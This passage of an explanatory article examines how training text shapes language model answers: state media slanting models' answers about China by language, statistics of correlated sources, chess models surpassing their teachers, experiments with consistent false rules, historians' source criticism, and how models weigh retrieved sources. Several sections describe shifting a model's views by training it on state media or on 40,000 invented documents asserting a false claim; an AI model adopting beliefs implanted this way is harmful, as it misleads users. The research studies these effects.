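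When asked about China in Chinese, the copy trained on scripted news gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time after only 6,400 articles. The other two copies also became more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web text answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered that the system is a hybrid, and the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. The scripted and unscripted articles covered similar events in the same period, so subject matter can't explain the difference between those two copies.

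The lean also spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the simplified Chinese of the training articles. It was weaker in Korean, and there was some effect in English.

A peer reviewer objected that a model trained on little besides government articles will naturally favor the government, while real training also includes neutral and critical articles. Waight and colleagues replied by pointing to the high match rates on leaders and institutions, and to the post-training that came after the articles. They accept that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism. The model was small and was trained on the articles late in pretraining, when text has more influence than it does at the start, so the size of the effect in a commercial model could be quite different.

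### What users of commercial models see

If a model relies more on Chinese text when someone writes to it in Chinese, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers into one language and asked nine research assistants, who did not know which prompt each answer came from, which answer in each pair was more favourable to its subject. On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is no better than chance.

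The researchers extended the comparison to GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3, using language models as judges. The answer to the Chinese prompt won 68.8% of the comparisons about China for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Greater capability does not seem to have removed the difference. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, which fits the idea that they had learned the Chinese government's outlook as well as its account of itself.

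Questions written by researchers can differ from those users ask, so Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with 822 real ChatGPT prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, and 130 similar questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites. They found the same difference, so ordinary users can encounter the lean without looking for it. However, the researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in their source were about Chinese politics. Half of those asked the model to write something, such as a school essay, and 30% sought information or an opinion.

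The last study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that most text in that language probably comes from one media system. The researchers used 4,941 prompts to ask models about each country in English and in its own language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government compared with the answers in English. For the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between languages, and some models were slightly more critical in the local language.

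The pattern also held when the comparison language was Spanish and, for most of the models, when it was Chinese. It disappeared when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so it is unlikely that some languages simply produce more positive answers about everything. These results do not establish that press control causes the pattern, because countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many other ways.

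### Other explanations

Waight and colleagues concede that each study has other possible explanations, some of them harmless. The most obvious is that people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, whatever the government does. Their experiment suggests that this is part of the explanation. General web text made Llama 2 somewhat more favourable even without the state media matches, although some of that text may reflect censorship or official phrasing that the search missed. Scripted news had a larger effect, so government text also contributes, but the studies do not show how much of the difference between Chinese and English comes from opinion and how much from government control.

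The 37-country comparison has a similar problem. Newspapers that compete for readers may print more bad news because it sells, and that competition could explain why answers are more critical in the languages of free countries. One reviewer pointed out that governments also differ in their ability to police the internet, and that languages differ in how much text they have online. The researchers added checks with other measures of media freedom and got similar results, but such checks cannot rule out everything that varies with press freedom.

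Developers may also contribute to the lean. If post-training makes a model cautious or critical about authoritarian governments mainly in English, its answers in other languages will seem favourable by comparison. Waight and colleagues doubted that post-training would generally favour such governments, and took their results as a sign that it had not removed the corpus's influence, but they could not inspect the companies' training to check.

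None of the comparisons between languages measures accuracy. The judges decided which answer was more favourable, and the less favourable answer could be the wrong one. English text may be too critical of a foreign government, just as Chinese text may be too favourable to the Chinese government. To find out which answer is more accurate, someone has to check the claims in both against evidence from outside the model.

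Several studies together suggest that state media influences commercial models. State media text is in open corpora, commercial models can reproduce parts of it, training a small model on it shifts that model in the predicted direction, and commercial models lean the same way. Another explanation might account for any one of these findings, but few would account for all of them. The size of the influence on a commercial model is unknown, because no outsider has been able to train one with and without the text.

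### Newer models

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated three of the studies on newer ones. According to the companion page *Model Audit*, all nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. They included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Messing, a co-author of the original paper, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language across 38 countries. The 38th is presumably China, which *Cross-National Audit* adds to the original 37 as a reference point.

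The researchers changed some of the methods. They now left out any question that a model refused to answer in either language, which removed 23.8% of the prompts for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Chinese-English comparison. For most models, a panel of six language models judged the answers. Several of the judges were also among the models tested, so they may share the slant they were judging.

Messing also found that newer models complete far more of the state media phrases. This is unsurprising, since larger models generally memorise more, but some of the increase may come from the new procedure. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, while the older ones could write only 64. The researchers applied the same looser matching to old and new models, looking for the expected words anywhere in the answer,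 but a longer answer offers more places to find a match.

Comparing a model's answers in two languages can miss a slant that both share. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, the Chinese answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the English one in only 59% of comparisons, as one might expect from a nearly neutral model. But its English answers were already strongly favourable to that government, and used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". When the researchers compared models with one another instead, it was the most favourable of the nine in both languages.

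For the same reason, a developer could hide the difference between languages without removing the slant. Waight and colleagues give the example of a system that translates every question into English without telling users. Users would then get the same answer in every language, with whatever slant the English training text had.

### Facts that change with the language

Whether a description is favourable is partly a matter of judgement, but models also give inconsistent answers about plain facts. In *The silence of the LLMs* (2025), Urman and Makhortykh asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's chatbot, in Russian, Ukrainian and English, about politicians and political issues. The chatbots differed considerably in how often they withheld information and how often they made false claims. A user who gets no answer in one language may not realise that the same chatbot would have answered in another.

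Vaccination schedules have no obvious political slant. Health authorities decide which vaccines children should have and at what age, so the right answer depends on the country. Waight and colleagues tested models on 41 schedules from more than 59 countries. The results suggest that health authorities, like state media, can shape a model's answers through what they publish, especially when their language is largely confined to one country. One reviewer said the results also showed information from large languages affecting answers in smaller ones. A parent who asks in a smaller language could then get another country's schedule, which would be wrong for them even if every document in the corpus were accurate.

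Such disagreements can arise because a model learns partly separately from each language's text. Waight and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models were more likely to give the same factual answer in two languages that shared more vocabulary. They likewise found that the lean from Chinese articles spread most easily to languages with a similar script. Nothing in pretraining makes a model reconcile its answers across languages, so an error repeated throughout one language's text can survive in that language's answers even when text in another language contradicts it.

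## Why millions of agreeing documents can count as a few

If writers share a mistake, a million documents that make the same claim may carry no more information than a handful of independent ones. Statisticians measure this with the *effective number of sources*, which is how many independent sources would carry as much information as the dependent ones.

### Counting sources that share errors

Take *n* sources that each estimate the same quantity, such as the size of a crowd. Assume that they are equally precise, so that every source's error has the same variance, *s*² (its average squared size). Assume also that the errors of any two sources have a correlation of *r*, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. To get the variance of the average estimate, add *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², then divide by *n*²:

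variance of the average = *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

The average of *m* independent sources has a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation of errors | 10 sources | 100 sources | 1,000,000 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

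The effective number of sources never exceeds 1/*r*, however many sources there are. The variance of the average is also *rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*n*. Adding sources shrinks the second term, the random error, but leaves the first term, the shared error, unchanged. If a typical reporter at a rally is off by 2,000 people and *r* is 0.2, the average of ten reporters is typically off by about 1,060 and the average of a million by about 890.

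Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this problem for people who consult several advisers, and found that the upper limits on precision and value tend to be "remarkably low". *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no votes, so it applies to more than numerical estimates.

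The value of *r* for a training corpus is usually unknown and differs from question to question. Studies of human experts suggest that it can be high. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled how experts come to agree and found that the overlap in the information available to them was central. So writers with different outlooks may still make the same mistake if they rely on the same few reports. Broomell and Budescu also cite correlations between experts' forecasts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures probably overstate the shared error, since good forecasters agree partly because they are right.

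*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured errors directly in nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise that figure above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some answers counted as wrong may be defensible readings, since the test included many sentences on which people disagree.

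Asking the same model again helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings from the same model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings, so getting the same answer ten times adds little evidence that it is correct.

Under this formula, a large body of text can still count as many sources. Suppose a million documents fall into 1,000 groups of 1,000, where the documents in each group copy one original and the originals are independent. The average correlation is then about 0.001, and the million documents count as 1,000 sources. Many people have measured the boiling point of water with their own equipment, so the documents that report it rest on many separate observations. At the other extreme, all the sites that copied one state media article, as in the Chinese web text that Waight and colleagues searched,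 count as one source for the claims in it. Estimating *r* requires finding out which documents depend on which.

An independent document can also deserve far more weight than its share of the text. Suppose a million documents carry as much information as five independent sources, and one more document is as precise as each of them but shares none of their errors. That document should get a weight of one sixth in the best estimate, but it gets only about one millionth in a simple average. Broomell and Budescu describe a related result by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who found that a new expert can be more valuable for lowering the group's average correlation than for being the most accurate individual.

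### A huge sample with a slight lean

The formula above treats a shared error as something that could have gone either way. In practice, who speaks often depends on what they have to say, which pushes the average in a definite direction. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out what this costs. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample average is exactly the product of three numbers:

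error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

*N* is the size of the population, *n* is the size of the sample, and *σ* measures how much people's answers differ. *ρ* is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. It is close to zero in a random sample, because a person's answer doesn't affect whether they are included.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large survey suggested a *ρ* of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, which means his voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. If half of 230 million eligible voters support him, and 0.95% of his supporters answer a poll compared with 1.05% of other eligible voters, *ρ* is −0.005. The poll would have 2.3 million responses and put his support at 47.5%, an error of 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of the same size.

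The usual margin of error for 2.3 million responses is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the pollster would be almost certain of a wrong figure. Doubling both response rates would double the sample and still give 47.5%, with a smaller margin of error. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong figure the Big Data Paradox.

Statisticians had a rare chance to check such errors in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, because the US government also counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of adults who had received a first dose. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group and Facebook ran the largest, which collected about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000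 responses per round was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 responses per round was off by 4.2 points, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate of the national rate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

The small poll did well largely because of how it found its respondents. Ipsos recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. The Facebook survey reached only active Facebook users. The share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 points lower in its sample than in the population, and its operators did not correct for education. The Census Bureau corrected for education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high, presumably because the people who answered also differed in ways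 the correction did not cover. A developer who gives more weight to an underrepresented language or region runs the same risk, because the people from that group who write online may differ from those who don't.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), the designers of the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of this analysis in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination, but argued that no single number can measure a survey's quality for every purpose. They had built theirs to detect local outbreaks and changes over time, which a biased survey can do if its bias stays roughly constant. They also tested how well it ranked the fifty states by vaccination rate, which a sample of ten people could not do. Matching its ranking would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people on 27 March 2021, one of its worst days, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

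The later paper *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) studied the Indian version of the survey, which had about 25,000 responses a week. Those responses were only as accurate as a random sample of 2 people for estimating the share of adults vaccinated, but as accurate as a random sample of about 1,900 for estimating the change in that share since the previous week. A smaller telephone survey in India, designed to be representative, was still off by 16 points, so careful sampling does not guarantee a good result either.

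### From surveys to text

A training corpus resembles the Facebook survey in that nobody drew it at random, and what people have to say affects whether they write it down. The web overrepresents plane crashes, for example, and collecting ten times as much of the same kind of text would leave the proportions about the same. The survey designers' defence may also apply to a corpus. If the exaggeration of how often planes crash has not changed much, the corpus could still show correctly that crashes have become rarer. But newspapers may pay more attention to crashes as they become rarer, which would make the trend wrong as well.

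The analogy also fails because Meng's equation needs a population of known size, and it is unclear what the population would be for a corpus. It could be everything anyone has written, everything people believe, or every true statement, and each choice would give a different *ρ*. The vaccination researchers could calculate *ρ* only because they had the official count, and most disputed claims have no such count.

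The equation also assumes that the recorded answers are true. People generally know whether they have been vaccinated, so most of the survey's error came from who answered. Reinhart and Tibshirani object that even this survey had some misreporting, which the equation cannot separate from selection. Documents can be false, and their writers read and copy one another, whereas survey respondents mostly answer on their own. A corpus can therefore have both selection bias and correlated errors.

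Some of the differences favour the corpus. A survey response is only a "yes" or "no", but a document can contain a proof, a photograph or a table of measurements. A reader who can follow a valid proof can settle a mathematical question with it, however many documents assert the opposite. A large model may sometimes be able to do the same, so its beliefs need not be an average of what its corpus contains. How closely they resemble an average depends on how training handles conflicting text.

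### How a chess model outplayed its teachers

A model trained to predict what people write can do better than those people when their mistakes differ. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with small models trained on records of online chess games between players below a certain rating. The training text included the moves and the result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

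A setting called temperature controls how a model chooses among its predictions. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with its predicted probability. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. At that setting, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, a model that samples in proportion to its learned probabilities cannot outperform the best player it learned from.

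Choosing the most probable move works like a vote. It removes errors that differ from person to person, but makes an error that most people share more frequent. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% split evenly among ten different blunders, 6% each. The model then plays the best move every time. But if those 60% all make the same blunder, the model makes it every time and does worse than the average player.

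The third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, played no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was a lack of variety, because moves in common positions varied less in those games than in the other two sets. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later listed this removal of errors as one of three ways a model can surpass its sources, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data help.

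### Random errors and a consistent false rule

Chess players' mistakes are probably a mixture of individual slips and common misunderstandings. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, separated the two by writing the errors himself. In the main experiments, models learned from math problems, each paired with one right solution and one wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random, so a step such as 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* might come out as 2*x* + 11. In others a single false rule produced every error in a given type of problem, so that, for example, *a*(*b* + *c*) always became *ab* + *c*.

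A model can rank the right answer above any particular wrong one merely by copying frequencies. This happens if half the solutions are right and the rest scatter over many wrong answers, because each wrong answer is then rare. To measure a preference for the right answer, Krestnikov therefore added up the probability of every wrong answer that the program generating the errors could have produced. By this measure, a model that copies frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50%.

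When the errors were random, the measured preference for the right answer in models with 86 million parameters was 59.0% on the main set of problems and 59.4% on a second set. Comparing the right answer with only one wrong answer would have given 77.6%, which greatly exaggerates the preference. Smaller models showed no preference on the main set, but on the second set it appeared from 12 million parameters. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the truth.

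The one exception came from a separate series of tests with differently designed errors, where 86-million-parameter models gave the right answer 55.6% of the time even though a single rule produced all the errors. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a false rule decide the outcome.

Frequency also mattered. When the training data had four random errors for every right solution, the right answer made up 20% of the solutions, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it about 36%. But when a consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the smallest models, with 3.5 million parameters, preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons. When the rule supplied 80%, they preferred it in 90%.

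Krestnikov repeated the main comparison on models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The right answer's share was 54% to 57% when the errors were random and 49% to 51% when they followed a consistent rule, so increasing size over this range did not help the models reject the rule. In another test, the errors varied but were predictable, because the size of each error depended on the last digit of one number in the problem. The right answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%. When the size of the error depended on all the numbers, in a way the models never learned to predict, the share stayed above half.

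These results suggest that the models resist errors they cannot predict, whether or not a predictable answer is true. The figures below 50% are harder to interpret, because the models may have moved toward the false answers or just become less sure of their arithmetic. They still gave the right answer more probability than the wrong answer that fit the pattern.

A test on ordinary prose gave a similar result for consistent errors. Krestnikov replaced the names of people, places and other things in Wikipedia paragraphs, using the same substitute each time a name appeared. Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. They preferred it about 70% of the time when the substitutes were random, but Krestnikov draws no conclusion from that figure because a model that only copied frequencies would have preferred the true paragraph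 nearly every time.

The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown, that training favours whatever a model can describe most compactly. One short set of rules covers all the right answers, while random errors have to be stored one by one. If so, the preference for the truth should grow as the false system takes longer to describe. But when Krestnikov tested false systems of increasing complexity, the preference stayed flat or fell. Compression is still a possible interpretation, but the experiments did not measure it.

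Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied text. Little else in these experiments contradicted the false rule either, whereas on the real web a false rule of arithmetic would clash with price lists, tax tables and computer programs. When Krestnikov added chained verification to the task, models did rank the right answer higher under a false rule, though Krestnikov did not apply the stricter measure to that version. A false account of a remote battle or a closed trial may clash with nothing else in the corpus, so shared errors of this kind are the most likely to survive training.

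### Copies in the prompt

Retrieval often returns several pages that repeat one another, so a model can also encounter copies when it answers. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open models handle this. They gave each model two tables that disagreed on one fact and named a different source for each. The tables described fictional people, places and organisations from an existing dataset, so the models could not rely on what they had learned in pretraining. Most models preferred a government agency or a newspaper to a private person or a social media account.

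Repetition reversed that preference. When two different social media accounts gave the same table, the models' answers shifted toward it by an average of 34 percentage points. When the same account's table appeared twice, they shifted by 30 points, although the second copy added no information. When the table appeared once with both accounts named above it, they shifted by only 6 points. The shift depended far more on how often the table appeared than on how many accounts gave it.

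The tests required a single choice without step-by-step reasoning, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems may do better. Telling the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore their original preference. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and told it to consider credibility. Together these steps cut the effect of repetition by almost 80% and kept most of the model's original preferences between sources.

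## How historians read sources that share a slant

Nearly every surviving account of the wars between Rome and Carthage comes from Roman writers or from Greeks close to them, and no Carthaginian history survives to compare with theirs. Historians still know a good deal about those wars because they use *source criticism*, a set of methods for judging what a document is good evidence of, even when its author took sides.

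The German historian Leopold von Ranke made methods for checking sources famous in 1824. In an appendix to his first book, he compared Francesco Guicciardini's *History of Italy*, then a standard authority on the wars of the early 1500s, with other texts. He concluded that Guicciardini had copied much of it from other writers and had invented speeches. Ranke preferred records by people who took part in events, such as ambassadors' reports. Scholars who later studied Guicciardini's papers found that he had also used Florentine state documents, and many thought Ranke too severe.

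The classic handbook is *Introduction to the Study of History* by Langlois and Seignobos (1904), first published in French in 1898. It separates external criticism, which establishes where a document came from, from internal criticism, which examines what the author meant and whether each statement is credible. Langlois and Seignobos thought students needed training in both because people naturally trust documents.

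### The working rules

A historian begins by establishing who wrote a document and for whom. Medieval popes relied on the Donation of Constantine, a decree in which the emperor supposedly gave the pope authority over the western empire. In 1440 Lorenzo Valla showed that its Latin did not fit the fourth century. For example, it listed "satraps", a Persian title, among Rome's officials. The decree is worthless as evidence about Constantine, but it is good evidence of what its forger, probably writing in the eighth century, wanted the pope to have.

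Historians also trace which documents copy others and count each family of copies once, which gives a rough estimate of the effective number of sources. *Flores historiarum* was perhaps the most popular chronicle of medieval England, but Langlois and Seignobos point out that its compiler took almost all of it from Roger of Wendover and Matthew Paris, so its agreement with them adds no evidence. They praise editors who print borrowed passages in small type, so readers can see at a glance how much of a chronicle is original.

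Authors often want their readers to believe something. Julius Caesar wrote about his war in Gaul for a Roman public whose support he needed, and he put the Gallic force that came to relieve the town of Alesia at about 250,000 foot soldiers. Historians doubt the figure because a bigger enemy made his victory more impressive. Langlois and Seignobos list other motives for distortion, including vanity, dislike and deference to public opinion. An honest author may also have been careless or unable to observe events well. Langlois and Seignobos warn historians against trusting a sincere tone and tell them to judge each statement separately. Caesar, for example, can be unreliable about the size of an army and still report accurately where he spent the winter.

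A statement that harms its author's own side deserves extra weight. Roman writers describe the battle of Cannae in 216 BC as a catastrophe for Rome. They would hardly have done so if Rome had won, so their reports are strong evidence that it lost. The number of Roman dead is less certain. Polybius puts it at about 70,000 and Livy at under 50,000, and both may have had some reason to exaggerate, because a terrible defeat made Rome's final victory more impressive.

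Details that an author mentions in passing are often more reliable than the main story, because the author had no reason to distort them. The Roman playwright Plautus gave a Carthaginian character in one of his comedies several lines in Punic, the language of Carthage. Because he wrote to amuse an audience, the play is a poor guide to how Carthaginians behaved, but linguists use those lines as evidence of how Punic sounded.

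The hardest rule is that a missing report is evidence that something did not happen only if the author would have known about it and recorded it. Marco Polo's book on China does not mention the Great Wall, but he may have had little to mention, because most of the stone and brick wall that tourists visit today was built after his time. Some readers have still taken the omission as a sign that he never went.

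Silence can also result from suppression. The Soviet census of 1937, taken after the famine of 1932–33, counted millions fewer people than the government expected. The government withheld the results and arrested leading statisticians. If a censor would remove any report of a famine, the press is silent whether or not people are starving, so its silence is no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1).

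### Where the rules run out

Biblical scholars use the term *multiple attestation* for the test of whether several independent sources report the same saying or event. Independent sources are hard to count. Most scholars think Matthew and Luke both draw on Mark's gospel and a lost collection of sayings known as Q. A saying that appears in both Mark and Q would then have two early sources. A minority argue that Luke's author read Matthew and that Q never existed, which would lower the count for many sayings. Scholars also disagree about whether John's author knew the other gospels.

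Even a correct count of independent witnesses doesn't settle whether a story is true. Two independent writers may both have heard a story that was already in circulation, so their agreement shows only that the story is old. A single witness can also be right. Langlois and Seignobos add that perfect agreement is less convincing than occasional agreement, because witnesses who tell the whole story in the same way have probably shared an account.

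Admissions against interest can mislead too. At the Moscow trials of the 1930s, defendants confessed to plots that had never existed. One described a meeting at the Hotel Bristol in Copenhagen, although no hotel of that name had stood there since 1917. Confessing seemed to be against the defendants' interest, but the police had left them little choice. Historians can rely on such admissions only when they know what pressures the author was under.

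Historians can also doubt too much. The French scholar Jean Hardouin decided that medieval monks had written most of the Latin classics, including works attributed to Virgil and Horace. Langlois and Seignobos call extreme distrust almost as harmful as extreme credulity, and give examples of genuine documents that overzealous critics had declared forgeries. They also hold that the only certain results of criticism are negative. Criticism can show that a document is no evidence for a claim, but the claim may still be true.

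### A literature in which treatments almost never failed

These rules also work on a whole scientific literature. In *Do certain countries produce only positive results?* (1998), Vickers, Goyal and colleagues searched Medline, a database of medical research, for summaries of trials from January 1966 to June 1995. Blinded reviewers decided which trials to include and whether the results were positive, and recorded the country of origin separately.

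The first part of the study covered trials that compared acupuncture with a placebo, no treatment or another treatment. Of 1,085 summaries, 252 met the criteria. Every trial from China, Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan favoured acupuncture, as did 10 of the 11 from Russia and the Soviet Union. There were 47 trials from China, Taiwan and Japan, according to an article quoted in *acupuncture and confirmation bias* (Cook, 2011). Only 56% of the 94 trials from the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom found a benefit.

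Practitioners in East Asia might have been better at acupuncture, so the second part of the study tested this explanation by looking at 405 trials of other treatments, drawn from 1,100 summaries.

| Place of publication | Trials in which the tested treatment did better |
|---|---|
| England | 75% |
| Japan | 89% |
| Taiwan | 95% |
| Russia and the Soviet Union | 97% |
| China | 99% |

No trial published in China, Russia or the Soviet Union found a tested treatment ineffective.

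Effective treatments alone would almost never produce such a record, because even a good treatment fails in some trials by chance. Researchers often plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If acupuncture worked for every condition and all 47 trials had that chance, the probability that all of them would succeed would be about 1 in 36,000.

The figures also limit how much a positive report can prove. Suppose a quarter of the trials published in China tested treatments that did nothing. Only 1% of all the trials lacked a positive result, so at most 4% of the trials of useless treatments did, and at least 96% reported success. A positive report was therefore at most 1/0.96, or about 1.04, times as likely for a treatment that worked as for one that did nothing. This likelihood ratio could be much higher for the English trials, because a quarter of them were not positive,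 although English journals may also have left out failures.

The rule about silence shows the problem most clearly. Trial reports exist to record results, and some of the trials must have failed, so the absence of reported failures needs an explanation. Vickers and colleagues suggest that failed trials may have gone unpublished. Ernst (2014), in *this is why we might as well forget about chinese acupuncture trials*, points instead to the researchers' interests. Chinese colleagues had told him that it would be very offensive to plan a study that might contradict one's peers. His evidence is hearsay, and both explanations could be true. Vickers worked at the Research Council for Complementary Medicine in London, which had no obvious reason to discredit trials that favoured acupuncture, so his team's finding has some of the weight of an admission against interest.

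A reader who accepts all this should give these positive reports little weight and rely on other evidence, which is different from concluding that the treatments do not work. Chinese researchers discovered the malaria drug artemisinin in the 1970s, and trials in many other countries have since confirmed that it works. *Acupuncture for Chronic Pain* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2012) pooled individual patients' data from randomised trials on four kinds of chronic pain and found that acupuncture did better than no acupuncture and modestly better than sham acupuncture. The 1998 figures also describe trials published before mid-1995, so they are weak grounds for dismissing a Chinese trial published today.

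### What a model can do without provenance

Vickers and colleagues could find the pattern because each summary came with the trial's country. A language model trained on the same summaries may have learned that many trials favoured acupuncture but not where they took place. Some of the historian's rules still work without that information, while others need documents that the model can look up.

| Rule | From training alone | With retrieval |
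|---|---|---|
| Establish the author and audience | Guess from style and content | Check the author, publisher and date |
| Count each family of copies once | Recognise stock phrases, with no count of the copies | Compare the texts and look for the original |
| Ask what the author wanted believed | Use general knowledge of governments, companies and parties | Look up this author's funding and past record |
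| Give weight to admissions against interest | Apply the rule where the text makes the author's side clear | Confirm who made the admission, and under what pressure |
| Use details mentioned in passing | Apply the rule to the text itself | Check the detail against other records |
| Interpret silence | Ask whether anyone would have recorded the event | Search registries, archives and other languages |

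A model can also draw on the work of source critics in its corpus when a subject is well studied, but nobody has done that work on obscure subjects. For example, it can learn from historians that Caesar's figures are doubtful, and from medical researchers that some countries' journals rarely reported failures.

*The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that pretraining text rarely comes with its provenance, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Models may still be able to learn which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that their models more readily absorbed new statements with a tag that had marked reliable statements earlier in training.

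Credentials inside the documents seem to matter less. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a large model on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. They made versions that credited the claim to well-known people and institutions, to fictional ones, or to nobody. The model adopted the claim equally well from all three. It mattered more that the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly. But every document in these tests supported the same claim, so the tests never set a credible source against a dubious one.

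### How models weigh the sources in front of them

Retrieval can give a model the source names that pretraining leaves out, but the model still has to use them. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a different figure. The 132 sites varied in reliability and popularity. The distance the models moved from their first answer correlated at only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models, up to GPT-5, were no better at favouring reliable sites. Schuster and colleagues also found a preference for popular sources, such as newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

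The models' ignorance of the sites explains only part of this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before answering again, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with expert-based scores. How the models then changed their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so they only partly used what they knew about the sites. Asking for a rating first helped them favour reliable sites, but the improvement was small when measured by the expert-based scores.

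In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested separately whether models could tell which source was better and whether they acted on it. In their invented scenarios, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. Someone who took those records at face value would always follow the better source, since a source that is right half the time adds nothing when there are two possible answers. Most of the stronger models could say which source had the better record. A model that relied on the records would reverse its choice when they were swapped. The swap completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices, moved Claude Opus 4.7's by 33 percentage points, and left Qwen3.8-27B's unchanged.

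Some models that made little use of a source's record did respond to where reports came from. Repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and having a second speaker relay it moved them by about 6. Giving the second speaker separate evidence moved them a further 59 points. The setting mattered a lot, though. Separate evidence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points in this test but by less than one point in another. Zhang and colleagues also found that prompts could help. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of swapping records on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to about 26, and organising them with an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.

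News readers rarely get such a clear account of who copied whom. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. The true share is probably higher, because many matching articles were outside the sample. They then gave four models news reports of false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when given one report and 90% when given three identical reports from different outlets. Telling it that all three were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference.

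Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when given the same note, although it had accepted 64% of them based on a single report. Three reprints should count as one source, but the model gave them less weight than that. It may have read the note as a hint that the story was false. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports a related problem, that an instruction about copied evidence can also make a model give less weight to evidence that is not copied.

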